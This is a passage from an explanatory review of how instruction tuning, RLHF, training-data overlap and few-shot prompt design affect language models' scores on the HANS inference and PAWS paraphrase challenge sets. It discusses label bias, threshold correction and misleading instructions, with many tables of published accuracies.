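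| XLM-R encoder, fine-tuned on PAWS | 15.2 | 31.4 |

The prompt with the lowest PAWS-X error missed half of the pairs that were certain to be paraphrases, while the one with the highest PAWS-X error missed only 9% of them. Choosing a prompt by its PAWS-X error would therefore give a model that rejects many paraphrases. The fine-tuned encoder had by far the lowest error on PAWS-X, but its average error over the whole benchmark was 27.5%, compared with 20.9% for Llama 3 with the plain "paraphrases" question.

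Some of the missed paraphrases are very simple. With all three questions, Llama 3 classified "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" as different in meaning. It made the same error with "The boy looked up the answer" and "The boy looked the answer up", which contain the same words. The shortcut would have given the right answer there, so these errors have some other cause.

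Llama 3 also judged some pairs with different meanings to be paraphrases, such as a story about "how babies think" and one about "how infants make decisions". These mistakes were less common. Its error rates on non-paraphrases from inference datasets ranged from under 1% to 13%, depending on the dataset and prompt.

A few of the apparent errors on PAWS may be mistakes in the labels. PAWS treats a sentence about 568 "wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" as different in meaning from a scrambled version in which "568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902". Llama 3 labelled them paraphrases with all three questions, and Michail and colleagues suspect that this label is correct, since "wz.1902" is a type of gun. Such cases are probably rare, because the encoder did worse on the whole benchmark when the researchers trained it on Llama 3's labels instead of the original ones, even when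 they changed a label to "paraphrase" only where all three questions agreed.

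## What does instruction tuning change?

One of the two Llama studies of HANS tested base models and the other tested instruction-tuned ones, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tuning. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested several base models alongside their tuned versions. On HANS, tuning mainly changed how readily a model answered "entailment". No tuned version was clearly better than its base model at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

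Instruction tuning also makes test scores harder to interpret, because some of the best-known collections of instruction data include MNLI, QQP and PAWS. A model trained on PAWS may score well on it for that reason alone, and a model trained on MNLI may learn the shortcuts that HANS targets.

### Ten models on 600 HANS items

Mueller and colleagues tested ten models on 600 HANS items, with 100 entailed and 100 non-entailed items for each of the three heuristics. Each prompt contained eight solved MNLI pairs, then gave the premise and asked whether it was "definitely true" that the hypothesis held, so the models answered yes or no instead of choosing among three labels. The table covers only direct answers; a later section deals with reasoning before answering. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps are in points. The last two columns are calculated from the scores on the three parts.

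| Model | Parameters | Training after pre-training | Entailed | Non-entailed | Balanced accuracy | Label gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-001 | 175 billion | human demonstrations and highly rated outputs | 58 | 82 | 70.0 | −25 |
| code-davinci-002 | undisclosed | none | 92 | 81 | 86.5 | 11 |
| text-davinci-002 | undisclosed | human demonstrations and highly rated outputs | 72 | 91 | 81.2 | −19 |
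| text-davinci-003 | undisclosed | reinforcement learning on human feedback | 97 | 70 | 83.7 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | undisclosed | undisclosed | 82 | 39 | 60.7 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 97 | 64 | 80.5 | 34 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | none | 98 | 60 | 79.0 | 37 |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | instruction tuning | 100 | 39 | 69.3 | 61 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | none | 94 | 68 | 80.8 | 26 |
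| CodeLlama | 34 billion | instruction tuning | 89 | 69 | 78.8 | 20 |

(For text-davinci-001, the paper's summary lists 56% on entailed items, but its scores on the three parts average 58%.)

Non-entailment accuracy alone is a poor guide to these models. By that measure, text-davinci-001 (82%) scores about the same as code-davinci-002 (81%), which Si and colleagues call GPT-3. But text-davinci-001 also rejected 42% of the true conclusions, so its balanced accuracy is 16 points lower than code-davinci-002's.

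With 300 items per label, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about four points in balanced accuracy between two models in the table. Six of the ten models scored between 78.8% and 83.7%, too close together to rank with confidence.

### Flan-PaLM accepts more false conclusions than PaLM

Google introduced PaLM, a base model, in 2022, and made Flan-PaLM by training it further on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Mueller and colleagues estimate that this added only 2 billion tokens to the 780 billion that PaLM had already trained on. The two models have the same size and pre-training, so comparing them is the study's cleanest test of instruction tuning.

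After tuning, accuracy fell from 60% to 39% on non-entailed items and rose from 98% to almost 100% on entailed items. The next table gives balanced accuracy on each part of HANS for PaLM and the other models with close relatives in the study.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM | 95.5 | 78.0 | 63.5 |
| Flan-PaLM | 88.5 | 68.0 | 51.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 90.0 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
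| text-davinci-002 | 91.0 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 91.5 | 88.0 | 63.0 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 88.0 | 75.5 | 73.0 |

Flan-PaLM scored lower than PaLM on all three parts. On the constituent part, it rejected only 3 of the 100 false conclusions, so it did barely better than a model that always answers "entailment".

Tuning may not have damaged PaLM's handling of sentence structure. Flan-PaLM answered "entailment" to 80% of the items, which limits its balanced accuracy to just under 70%. It scored 69.3%, so nearly every pair it rejected was non-entailed. As with LLaMA-2-Chat 70B, the model may have separated the pairs fairly well but used too low a threshold for "entailment". Its answer probabilities would show whether it did, but the paper reports only its answers. Even so, someone who used Flan-PaLM with this prompt would have accepted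 many more false conclusions than someone who used PaLM.

### Two tuned OpenAI models moved in opposite directions

The OpenAI models show that instruction tuning doesn't always make a model answer "entailment" more often. According to Mueller and colleagues, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002 on instructions and human-labelled examples. Its successor, text-davinci-003, had similar pre-training, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.

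The balanced accuracies of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, 81.2% and 83.7%, are within sampling error of each other, but the newer model accepts more conclusions, whether or not they are entailed. On entailed items, text-davinci-002 scored 72% and text-davinci-003 scored 97%. On non-entailed items, they scored 91% and 70%, so looking at those items alone would exaggerate any damage from RLHF.

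One instruction-tuned model was stricter than the base model, code-davinci-002, and the other was more lenient. The label gap was 11 points for code-davinci-002, −19 for text-davinci-002 and 27 for text-davinci-003. Code-davinci-002 also had the highest balanced accuracy of all ten models, although its small lead over text-davinci-003 could be due to chance.

Changing the prompt can affect scores at least as much as instruction tuning does here. The same model, code-davinci-002, averaged 75% on HANS with Si and colleagues' 16-example prompt, 11 points lower than here. The largest drop from a base model to its tuned version in the table is just under 10 points.

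### The tentative claim about human preferences

Mueller and colleagues suggest that RLHF may harm generalisation, but they call this finding preliminary. Their main evidence comes from two other tasks, adapted from earlier research, that test whether a model follows a grammatical rule or a shortcut.

In one task, the model turns a statement into a yes/no question. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front. In the eight solved examples, the main auxiliary is also the first one in the sentence, so the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary works equally well. In the test sentences, the two rules give different results. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the correct question starts with "Haven't", but the shortcut produces one that starts with "Have". In the other task, the model changes verbs from the past to the present tense,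 and the shortcut is to make each verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject.

On sentences like those in the prompt, text-davinci-003 did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models. On sentences where the shortcut fails, it did consistently worse than text-davinci-002. This is better evidence than the HANS scores, because the model had learned the familiar version of the task and lost accuracy only where the two rules give different answers. But each result comes from 100 test sentences that differ mostly in vocabulary, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

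That pair doesn't cleanly separate models with and without human feedback either, because OpenAI had already used people's ratings to choose some of the outputs on which it fine-tuned text-davinci-002. The two models therefore differ in how OpenAI used human judgements, and possibly in other ways it did not publish. Mueller and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning on outputs chosen this way preserves sensitivity to sentence structure better than reinforcement learning does. Testing this would require varying only the training method, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's models.

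Some wider evidence supports the idea that training on human feedback can make models worse in some ways. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) note in *The Flan Collection* that earlier models trained this way improved on open-ended tasks but got worse on many traditional language tasks, an effect known as the "alignment tax". This is a general loss of accuracy, though, not specifically a greater reliance on shortcuts.

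GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest balanced accuracy of the ten models and accepted 91 of the 100 false conclusions on the constituent part. OpenAI built it using methods based on those behind text-davinci-003 and optimised it for chat, but published neither its size nor full details of its training. Its poor results could therefore be due to chat training, a smaller model or something else.

### Do data and method matter more than size?

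Mueller and colleagues conclude from all three tasks that training data and training method explain more of the differences between models than size does. The HANS results support part of this. PaLM has 16 times as many parameters as CodeLlama, yet their balanced accuracies are almost identical, at 79.0% and 78.8%. PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the same size but differ by 10 points.

The claim that data and method explain the differences is harder to support. The paper lists no size for five of the ten models, and most of the other training details for OpenAI's models are estimates. It also tests only the largest available PaLM and Llama models, so it doesn't compare two sizes trained in the same way. The study shows that size is a poor predictor across families, but it can't measure how much size matters within a family.

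Llama 2 and CodeLlama differ in several ways, which makes their scores hard to interpret. Llama 2 scored 68% on non-entailed items and CodeLlama scored 69%, although CodeLlama has half as many parameters. Meta made CodeLlama by training a Llama 2 model on another 500 billion tokens of code. Mueller and colleagues tested its instruction-tuned version because it had done best in preliminary experiments, and they compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to fit on one graphics processor. The similar scores could mean that none of these differences matters, or that a loss from CodeLlama's smaller size cancelled out a gain from its extra training.

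The results on the separate parts make the second explanation plausible. Llama 2 beat CodeLlama by 12.5 points on the subsequence part but trailed it by 10 on the constituent part, so the two models had different weaknesses that happened to average out. Training on code may not explain CodeLlama's strengths, because Mueller and colleagues found that it helped on the two grammar tasks but gave no consistent advantage on HANS.

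### GPT-3 variants on PAWS

The main GPT-3 result on PAWS also depends heavily on the model variant. Besides code-davinci-002, Si and colleagues tested two older models, again with 16 QQP examples in the prompt. The table shows the models' scores in per cent, along with the scores for always giving the same answer.

| Model or constant answer | Instruction-tuned? | QQP | PAWS-QQP | Generalisation gap (points) |
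| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002 | no | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-001, 175 billion parameters | yes | 72.4 | 42.4 | 30.0 |
| text-curie-001, 6.7 billion parameters | probably | 40.1 | 32.1 | 8.0 |
| Always "paraphrase" | – | 36.8 | 28.2 | 8.6 |
| Always "not paraphrase" | – | 63.2 | 71.8 | −8.6 |

Si and colleagues don't say how OpenAI trained text-curie-001, but its name suggests that it belongs to the same tuned generation as text-davinci-001.

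When prompted, text-davinci-001, which has 175 billion parameters, did no better on PAWS than the fine-tuned encoders. Its score of 42.4% is within sampling error of BERT-large's 40.1%, and implies that it classified at most 59% of the non-paraphrases correctly. Code-davinci-002 classified at least 63% of them correctly. The advantage that Si and colleagues found for prompting on PAWS is therefore specific to one model, and prompting a large model was not enough to produce it.

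Instruction tuning may not have caused the 31-point difference between those two models. The base model is also newer, and Mueller and colleagues estimate that it was trained on about 100 billion more tokens, many of them code. This experiment has no reported PAWS score for the base model behind text-davinci-001, so we can't separate the effects of tuning from those of pre-training.

The two older models allow a rough comparison of sizes. The larger one scored 10 points higher on PAWS, but the smaller one, text-curie-001, could hardly do the task. Its scores on both sets are close to what it would get by always answering "paraphrase". Its generalisation gap is the smallest of the three only because it failed the ordinary test too.

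### Tuning without paraphrase or inference data

The original FLAN experiments give a better idea of how instruction tuning can affect performance on PAWS. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter Google base model, on more than 60 datasets. They grouped the datasets into clusters by type of task and, for each evaluation, trained a separate version of the model without the cluster being tested. Because paraphrase and inference are so similar, they left out both clusters when testing either one, so the version they tested on PAWS was tuned on no paraphrase or inference data.

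| Dataset | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot | Best constant answer | T5-11B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 43.7 | 51.1 | 60.8 | about 33 | 92.2 |
| QQP | 58.9 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 63.2 | 90.6 |
| PAWS-Wiki | 53.5 | 61.5 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 91.9 |

The base model scored below the best constant answer on both paraphrase sets, even with examples in the prompt. FLAN scored above that baseline on both. Tuning on other tasks evidently helped the model follow the paraphrase instruction, and some of that improvement carried over to sentences with nearly the same words. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the base model had a different prompt style and fewer examples.

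FLAN still fell 26 points short of the fine-tuned T5 on PAWS-Wiki. FLAN's instruction tuning had not covered this task, but the examples in its prompts came from PAWS-Wiki itself.

Whether tuning helped depended on model size. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from 422 million to 137 billion parameters and tested them on inference, factual questions and commonsense reasoning, none of which were in the tuning data. Tuning helped the 68- and 137-billion-parameter models but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suspect that the small models used up their capacity on the tuning tasks.

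This limit doesn't apply to all small models. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) obtained clear gains on unseen tasks, including inference, with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model based on T5. They used a different architecture and more varied prompts than FLAN. An 8-billion-parameter chat model from 2024 may also behave differently from FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model from 2021.

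### Which collections contain the tests' training data?

Whether HANS and PAWS are still out of distribution depends on which datasets developers included in the tuning data and which they held out.

| Collection | Models | MNLI | QQP | PAWS | Held out for evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN (2021) | FLAN | yes | yes | yes | the cluster under test; both inference and paraphrase when testing either |
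| T0 training mixture (2021) | T0 | no | yes | yes | all inference datasets and three other types of task |
| Flan 2022 | Flan-T5, Flan-PaLM | almost certainly | almost certainly | almost certainly | two general benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard |

A model called "FLAN" may therefore have trained on PAWS or may not have. Wei and colleagues left PAWS out of the training data for the version they tested on it, but included it for the version they tested on translation.

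HANS is a fair test of inference for T0 because Sanh and colleagues left every inference dataset out of its training. They argued that most people can judge whether one sentence follows from another without any training in the task. But they did train T0 on QQP and PAWS, so a high PAWS score would be no evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar paraphrases.

Flan 2022 is the largest of the three collections, with about 1,800 tasks. Longpre and colleagues built it by combining FLAN, the Super-Natural Instructions collection and the full pool of prompted datasets that T0's training data came from. They used four inference datasets to measure performance on tasks the models had trained on. Flan 2022 probably also includes MNLI, QQP and PAWS-Wiki, since FLAN did.

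PaLM was tested on HANS, which contains an unfamiliar kind of pair, after seeing eight MNLI examples in a prompt. Flan-PaLM had almost certainly also trained on MNLI, so its HANS result should be interpreted more like that of an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI and then tested on HANS.

### How exposure can raise one score and lower another

Training on PAWS can raise a model's score in several ways. The model may learn to pay attention to word order, the ability the test is meant to measure. It may learn how strictly the PAWS annotators applied the word "paraphrase". Or it may learn that pairs with nearly identical words are often not paraphrases, which is the opposite of the shortcut of assuming that similar wording means paraphrase. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, PAWS training pairs more than doubled BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP. Training on PAWS-Wiki would probably help on PAWS-QQP as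 well, because both sets use word swapping.

Training on MNLI could have the opposite effect on HANS. Wei and colleagues capped each dataset at 30,000 training examples. A random MNLI sample of that size contains about 185 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and only about 20 of those are exceptions to the overlap rule. An instruction-tuned model trained on this sample gets the same lopsided evidence as BERT, but much less of it.

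Even a small amount of MNLI data may be enough to encourage the shortcut. Flan-PaLM got 99.7% of the entailed HANS items right and 39.0% of the non-entailed ones. LLaMA 3.1 8B had almost exactly the same scores after Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 MNLI examples. The models, prompts and numbers of test items were different, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but both results fit the idea that MNLI training encourages the shortcut.

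Another possible explanation is that the many yes/no questions from other datasets in Flan 2022 made "yes" a more likely answer in general. A version of Flan-PaLM tuned without any inference data would help to separate the two explanations. There is little sign that the collection included HANS itself, because BERT reached 100% after training on similar items.

Exposure can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of several sizes on increasing numbers of tasks and measured their accuracy on eight tasks included in the tuning. Accuracy peaked at around 200 tasks and fell as more were added, but larger models peaked later and lost less. A larger instruction-tuned model may therefore keep more of what it learned from MNLI or PAWS. That could make it look better on PAWS and worse on HANS, even if size had no effect on how well it handles unfamiliar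 sentences.

### Commercial models rarely come with a list of training data

Outsiders can't check any of this for most commercial models, because developers rarely publish their instruction-tuning datasets. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2023 that leading research increasingly relied on private data. GPT-4o's 82% on HANS could reflect a general ability, training on similar sentences, or both. The contamination check by Madaan and colleagues can't show which, because it covered the pre-training text of base models, not instruction data.

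Language models' answers about their own training data are unreliable, so they can't replace a list of what the data included. Mueller and colleagues asked the GPT models whether their training data included the data for the two grammar tasks, and none answered yes. Google's Bard, which they did not otherwise test, answered that its training data included test sets like HANS.

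## How much do the results depend on the prompt and its examples?

Changing only the prompt can move a model's HANS score by more than 20 percentage points, more than most differences between models in the earlier sections. Examples in a prompt show a model how to answer, but they also change how readily it gives each label, and some reveal how the test pairs work. A higher score after adding examples may therefore come from a better balance between the labels, without the model getting better at telling the pairs apart.

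### Two examples help a lot, but more help only some models

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* contains the most detailed study of examples on HANS. Researchers at Microsoft and NVIDIA turned all 30,000 HANS items into true-or-false questions and tested MT-NLG, their 530-billion-parameter base model, on them. They took the solved examples from a separate set of 30,000 pairs made from the same templates. In their standard set-up, no example came from the same subcase as the test item, so none had the same construction. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing scores 50% on HANS and about 33% on ANLI.

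| Model and test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-NLG, HANS | 51.6 | 60.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), HANS | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| MT-NLG, ANLI, second round | 36.6 | 39.7 | 39.6 |
| GPT-3, ANLI, second round | 35.4 | 33.9 | 34.0 |

The researchers give two reasons why the first two examples help so much. Without examples, MT-NLG assigned an average of only 70% of its next-word probability to "True" and "False", and the rest went to invalid answers. With two examples, the share for "True" and "False" rose to 100%. The model was also strongly biased towards one of the two answers without examples, and two examples reduced that bias.

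The label preference probably matters more for the score. On ANLI, the researchers took the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's answer, and they describe the HANS format as similar. Under that method, only the comparison between "True" and "False" counts, so probability that goes to other words doesn't affect the score. The rise from 70% to 100% suggests that the model had recognised the kind of question, but it can't correct a wrong answer, whereas losing a strong preference for one label can. MT-NLG's 51.6% without examples is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't do the task, since a model that nearly always gives the same answer scores about 50% however well it could rank the pairs.

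For most saved versions of MT-NLG, accuracy peaked at two examples. Only the largest and best-trained models benefited from more, particularly the version trained on 270 billion tokens. GPT-2 did not score clearly above chance with any number of examples. The researchers speculate that extra examples distract weaker models from the pair to be judged, while stronger models can pick out the relevant parts of the prompt, but they did not test this. If they are right, a few-shot comparison of model sizes partly measures how well each model handles a long prompt. Llama 3.1's HANS scores, by contrast, kept rising up to about ten examples.

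More examples can also improve one score and lower another. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 with 4 and with 16 examples from QQP:

| Examples | QQP | PAWS-QQP | Generalisation gap (points) | Possible balanced accuracy on PAWS-QQP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | −2.3 | 65 to 86 |
| 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 | 53 to 82 |

The last column shows the range that is consistent with each PAWS-QQP score, given that 191 of the 677 pairs are paraphrases. The two ranges overlap so much that GPT-3 may have been no better at telling the pairs apart with four examples. The four-example prompt may instead have made GPT-3 answer "not paraphrase" too often. That could explain the whole pattern, because it would lower the score on QQP and raise it on PAWS-QQP, where 72% of the pairs are not paraphrases.

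Changing the number of examples shifted GPT-3's generalisation gap by 12 points and reversed its sign. The four-example result alone would suggest that GPT-3 does better on the challenge set than on the ordinary one.

### Examples from the familiar dataset or from the challenge set

When the MT-NLG researchers allowed examples from the same subcase as the test item, accuracy rose substantially as they added more examples. They conclude that prompted models, like fine-tuned ones, do best when the examples and test items follow the same pattern, and that prompting does not automatically fix poor generalisation.

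HANS makes this kind of match unusually helpful. All 1,000 items in a subcase have the same label, so a model can get an item right by finding an example with the same construction and copying its label. If someone draws examples evenly from the 30 subcases, the chance that at least one of *n* examples matches the test item is:

*Chance of a match* = 1 − (29 ÷ 30)ⁿ

The chance that at least one example in the prompt shares the test item's template is 7% with two examples and 66% with 32. A HANS score that rises with the number of examples can therefore reflect template matching as well as a better grasp of sentence structure. The Llama 3.1 prompts for HANS also contained HANS pairs, so matching may have contributed to those results too.

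Yuan and colleagues tested more directly how the source of the examples affects accuracy. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo no examples, MNLI examples, or examples from the same challenge set as the test item. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailed constituent items, and balanced accuracies and label gaps calculated from their scores.

| Source of examples | Constituent, non-entailed | Balanced: lexical overlap | Balanced: subsequence | Balanced: constituent | Average label gap (points) |
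| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.2 | 76.7 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 4 |
| MNLI | 9.3 | 66.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 | 70 |
| Same challenge set | 35.0 | 88.3 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 23 |

Adding MNLI examples to the prompt mainly changed which mistakes GPT-3.5-Turbo made on the constituent items. Accuracy on the non-entailed items fell from 40.2% to 9.3%, but balanced accuracy fell by less than one point. With or without the examples, the model could hardly distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs.

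GPT-3.5-Turbo's zero-shot behaviour helps explain the change. Yuan and colleagues found that, without examples, the model answered "neutral" too often on ordinary MNLI pairs. On HANS, "neutral" counts as non-entailment, so this tendency would have produced some correct answers for the wrong reason. With MNLI examples, the model's accuracy on the ordinary pairs rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, possibly because the tendency weakened, and it answered "entailment" far more often on HANS.

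Yuan and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that even examples from the challenge sets leave the model worse off than no examples. They argue that shortcuts from pre-training outweigh what the examples teach. With these examples, non-entailment accuracy was slightly lower on two of the three HANS parts, but balanced accuracy was 5 to 12 points higher on all three. Accuracy also rose on the sets with added negation, irrelevant phrases and Bible style. The HANS drop from 40.2% to 35.0% may be due to chance. All the HANS scores with challenge-set examples match whole numbers of correct answers out of 300, and if each score does come from 300 questions, the 35.0% has a margin of error of about five points.

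MNLI examples did not have the same effect on every model. These are averages over the three parts of HANS, again calculated from Yuan and colleagues' scores:

| Model | Balanced accuracy, no examples | Balanced accuracy, MNLI examples | Label gap, no examples | Label gap, MNLI examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63.0 | 58.8 | 4 | 70 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73.6 | 74.2 | 18 | 42 |
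| Mistral-7B | 67.8 | 70.0 | −28 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 12 | 6 |

The examples pushed three of the four models towards "entailment", as they did LLaMA-2-Chat 70B. Balanced accuracy fell by four points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and changed little for the other three. GPT-4, by far the most accurate of the four, did not shift towards "entailment". The prompt seems less likely to bias a model towards particular labels if the model does the task well, but a single model is weak evidence for this.

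### Do examples only specify the task?

Si and colleagues suggest that examples mainly show a model what the task is, rather than what kind of text to expect. They tested GPT-3 on six unfamiliar reading comprehension datasets, with eight examples taken either from other datasets or from the one being tested. GPT-3 averaged 77.2 on F1 in both cases, where F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer.

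Examples in the prompt have fewer ways to affect answers in reading comprehension than in HANS or PAWS. The model answers in free text, so the examples can't bias it towards one of two labels. It also can't infer the answer from the form of the question, as it can with a HANS item. Si and colleagues never put HANS or PAWS pairs in the prompt, so their result doesn't show what effect such examples would have.

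In *Mind the instructions*, Weber and colleagues prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models with examples from either the familiar dataset or the challenge set (HANS or PAWS), then tested them on the challenge set. The source of the examples made little difference to these prompted models, but it made a large difference to RoBERTa models fine-tuned on one dataset or the other.

Weber and colleagues removed much of what changed the scores in the other experiments. They balanced the labels in every prompt, drew new examples for each test item and used several instruction templates, so an unbalanced set of examples could not bias all the answers towards the same label. However, they fitted one trend for all the inference tests, which could hide an effect confined to one part of HANS. Yuan and colleagues' two example sources also differ in the number of labels, with three in MNLI and two in HANS.

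The results are compatible if examples affect a model in three ways. First, they show it what the task is and which answers it may give, and pairs from any dataset are enough for this. Second, they shift the model's preference between labels. This shift depends on the particular examples, and careful balancing can reduce it. Third, strong models can learn from them how a construction relates to a label, but only if the examples contain that construction or a similar one. MNLI examples almost never do, so they can make a model more likely to answer "entailment" without removing its existing shortcut.

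### The mix of labels and their order

The mix of labels in the examples strongly affected MT-NLG's answers. The more non-entailed examples the prompt contained, the more often the model answered "non-entailment". The researchers used this to correct the model's label bias. In prompts with two examples, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73% when both examples were entailed pairs.

This implies that with ordinary two-example prompts, the model was answering "non-entailment" too often, whereas the overlap shortcut would produce too many "entailment" answers. But a model can favour "non-entailment" on average and still use word overlap to decide which pairs to label "entailment".

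When all the examples in a prompt have the same kind of answer, GPT-3 can give that answer to nearly every question. Si and colleagues tested it on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups in which half the questions lack the information needed to answer them. When all eight examples were unanswerable questions, with answers such as "cannot be determined", GPT-3 got 99.9% of the unanswerable questions right but only 13.2% of the answerable ones. With a balanced set of examples, it got 96.8% and 76.0%.

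Small random samples often have an unbalanced mix of labels. About 37% of QQP pairs are duplicates, so four random pairs contain no duplicate about one time in six, while 16 random pairs almost always contain at least one. If Si and colleagues drew the four QQP examples for their PAWS test purely at random, such an imbalance could explain part of the difference between 80.5% and 73.7%.

*The ICL Consistency Test* reports that giving LLaMA and Alpaca examples that all had the same label generally lowered accuracy on ANLI, an inference test, especially for the larger models. Using QQP pairs as the examples had a similar effect. Larger models may make more use of the examples in a prompt, including unhelpful ones.

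The order of the examples also matters. The MT-NLG researchers got the best results by shuffling or alternating the labels instead of grouping them, though they give no figures. Si and colleagues measured the effect of order on a different task. They asked GPT-3 which person a pronoun referred to, in sentences that either fitted or contradicted a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. On the harder sentences, with 16 shuffled examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was 8 points more accurate when the sentence fitted the stereotype than when it contradicted it. The gap grew to 13 points when the stereotypical examples came last and to 21 when the counter-stereotypical ones did. The effect of a particular order is hard to predict without testing it, because models don't simply repeat the kind of answer they read last.

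### Moving the decision threshold

A model that scores "True" and "False" separately gives more information than its final answer. We can turn the two probabilities into an entailment score and compare it with a threshold, normally 0.5:

*Entailment score* = P("True") ÷ (P("True") + P("False"))

Suppose a model scores every entailed pair 0.9 and every non-entailed pair 0.7. With the usual threshold, it answers "entailment" every time and gets 50% on HANS. With a threshold of 0.8, it gets 100%. Moving the threshold doesn't change the model or how it ranks the pairs, so it corrects a label preference without adding any ability.

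The MT-NLG researchers raised the model's HANS accuracy from 73.2% in their main results to 78.6% by using more examples and a different threshold. LLaMA-2-Chat 70B and Flan-PaLM might gain from the same changes, because they rarely rejected an entailed pair but accepted most pairs that were not entailed.

The researchers also published MT-NLG's accuracy on each of the 30 subcases, using 32 examples and a similar correction to its scores. The subcases average 75.4%, so the 78.6% must come from a slightly different set-up. Grouped by heuristic, the results in per cent are:

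| HANS part | Entailed | Non-entailed | Balanced accuracy | Label gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 63.8 | 97.5 | 80.7 | −33.7 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 60.9 | 72.4 | 23.1 |
| Constituent | 76.1 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 5.9 |
| Average | 74.6 | 76.2 | 75.4 | −1.6 |

The correction almost eliminated the average label gap, leaving it at −1.6 points, but large gaps remain within the parts. The average alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had stopped using the shortcut. MT-NLG accepted both true and false conclusions more often when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise than when it rearranged them. No single threshold can fix this, because the lexical overlap part needs a lower one and the subsequence part a higher one.

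The errors on individual subcases are just as uneven. MT-NLG was right on 97.5% of the pairs that swap subject and object, but it recognised the entailment in only 46% of pairs such as "The secretary and the lawyers called the president" and "The secretary called the president", which most people would find easy. It did worst, at 26%, on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", which people also misread.

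Choosing the threshold with the test labels makes the result too optimistic, just as choosing a fine-tuning checkpoint by its HANS score does. Centring the scores so that the model gives each answer equally often needs no labels, but it assumes that the two labels are about equally common, which is true of HANS but far from true of PAWS-QQP. It is safer to set the threshold on separate labelled pairs, or to measure the model's bias towards one answer with a prompt that contains no real sentences and then subtract it.

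### Misleading instructions and changed answer words

Instructions affect scores, but not always through their meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for presenting an NLI pair. Some contain a sensible question, such as whether "we are justified in saying" the hypothesis. Others contain an unrelated question, such as whether the text is sports news, or an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. One uses the question of whether the sentences have many similar words, which is close to asking the model to use the overlap shortcut.

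With 16 examples from RTE in the prompt, GPT-3 did about equally well with sensible, misleading and irrelevant templates. It did much worse only when the template added no words of its own. The other models in the few-shot tests learned from the examples by updating their weights, so only GPT-3's result applies to prompting. Webson and Pavlick found no qualitative difference when they repeated the study on HANS.

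It may be reasonable for a model to ignore a misleading instruction when 16 correct examples make the real task clear. The zero-shot results are harder to explain this way, because the prompt contains no examples. T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, scored 78% on RTE when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a sensible question. A model that judged grammar would have scored only 52.7%, because every RTE sentence is grammatical and it would always have answered yes. T0++ may instead have recognised the layout of two sentences and a yes/no question, so a good zero-shot score doesn't show that a model followed the instruction.

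GPT-3's large size (175 billion parameters) did not make it more sensitive to an instruction's meaning. Instruction tuning had mixed effects. Without examples, T0++ was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between sensible templates and every other kind. After training on a few examples, the T0 models were in some ways less sensitive to the difference between proper and misleading instructions than T5 models of the same size that had not been instruction-tuned.

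The choice of answer words had a larger effect than the choice of instruction. For ALBERT, a small encoder trained on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points. T0 learned faster with an irrelevant question answered by "yes" or "no" than with a sensible one answered by "cat" or "dog". Even "agree" and "disagree" worked less well than "yes" and "no". These models were fine-tuned, so the effects may differ in size when models are only prompted. The results still make the apparently reversed answer words in Mosbach and colleagues' QQP experiment a serious concern.

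### New phrasings and small changes of layout

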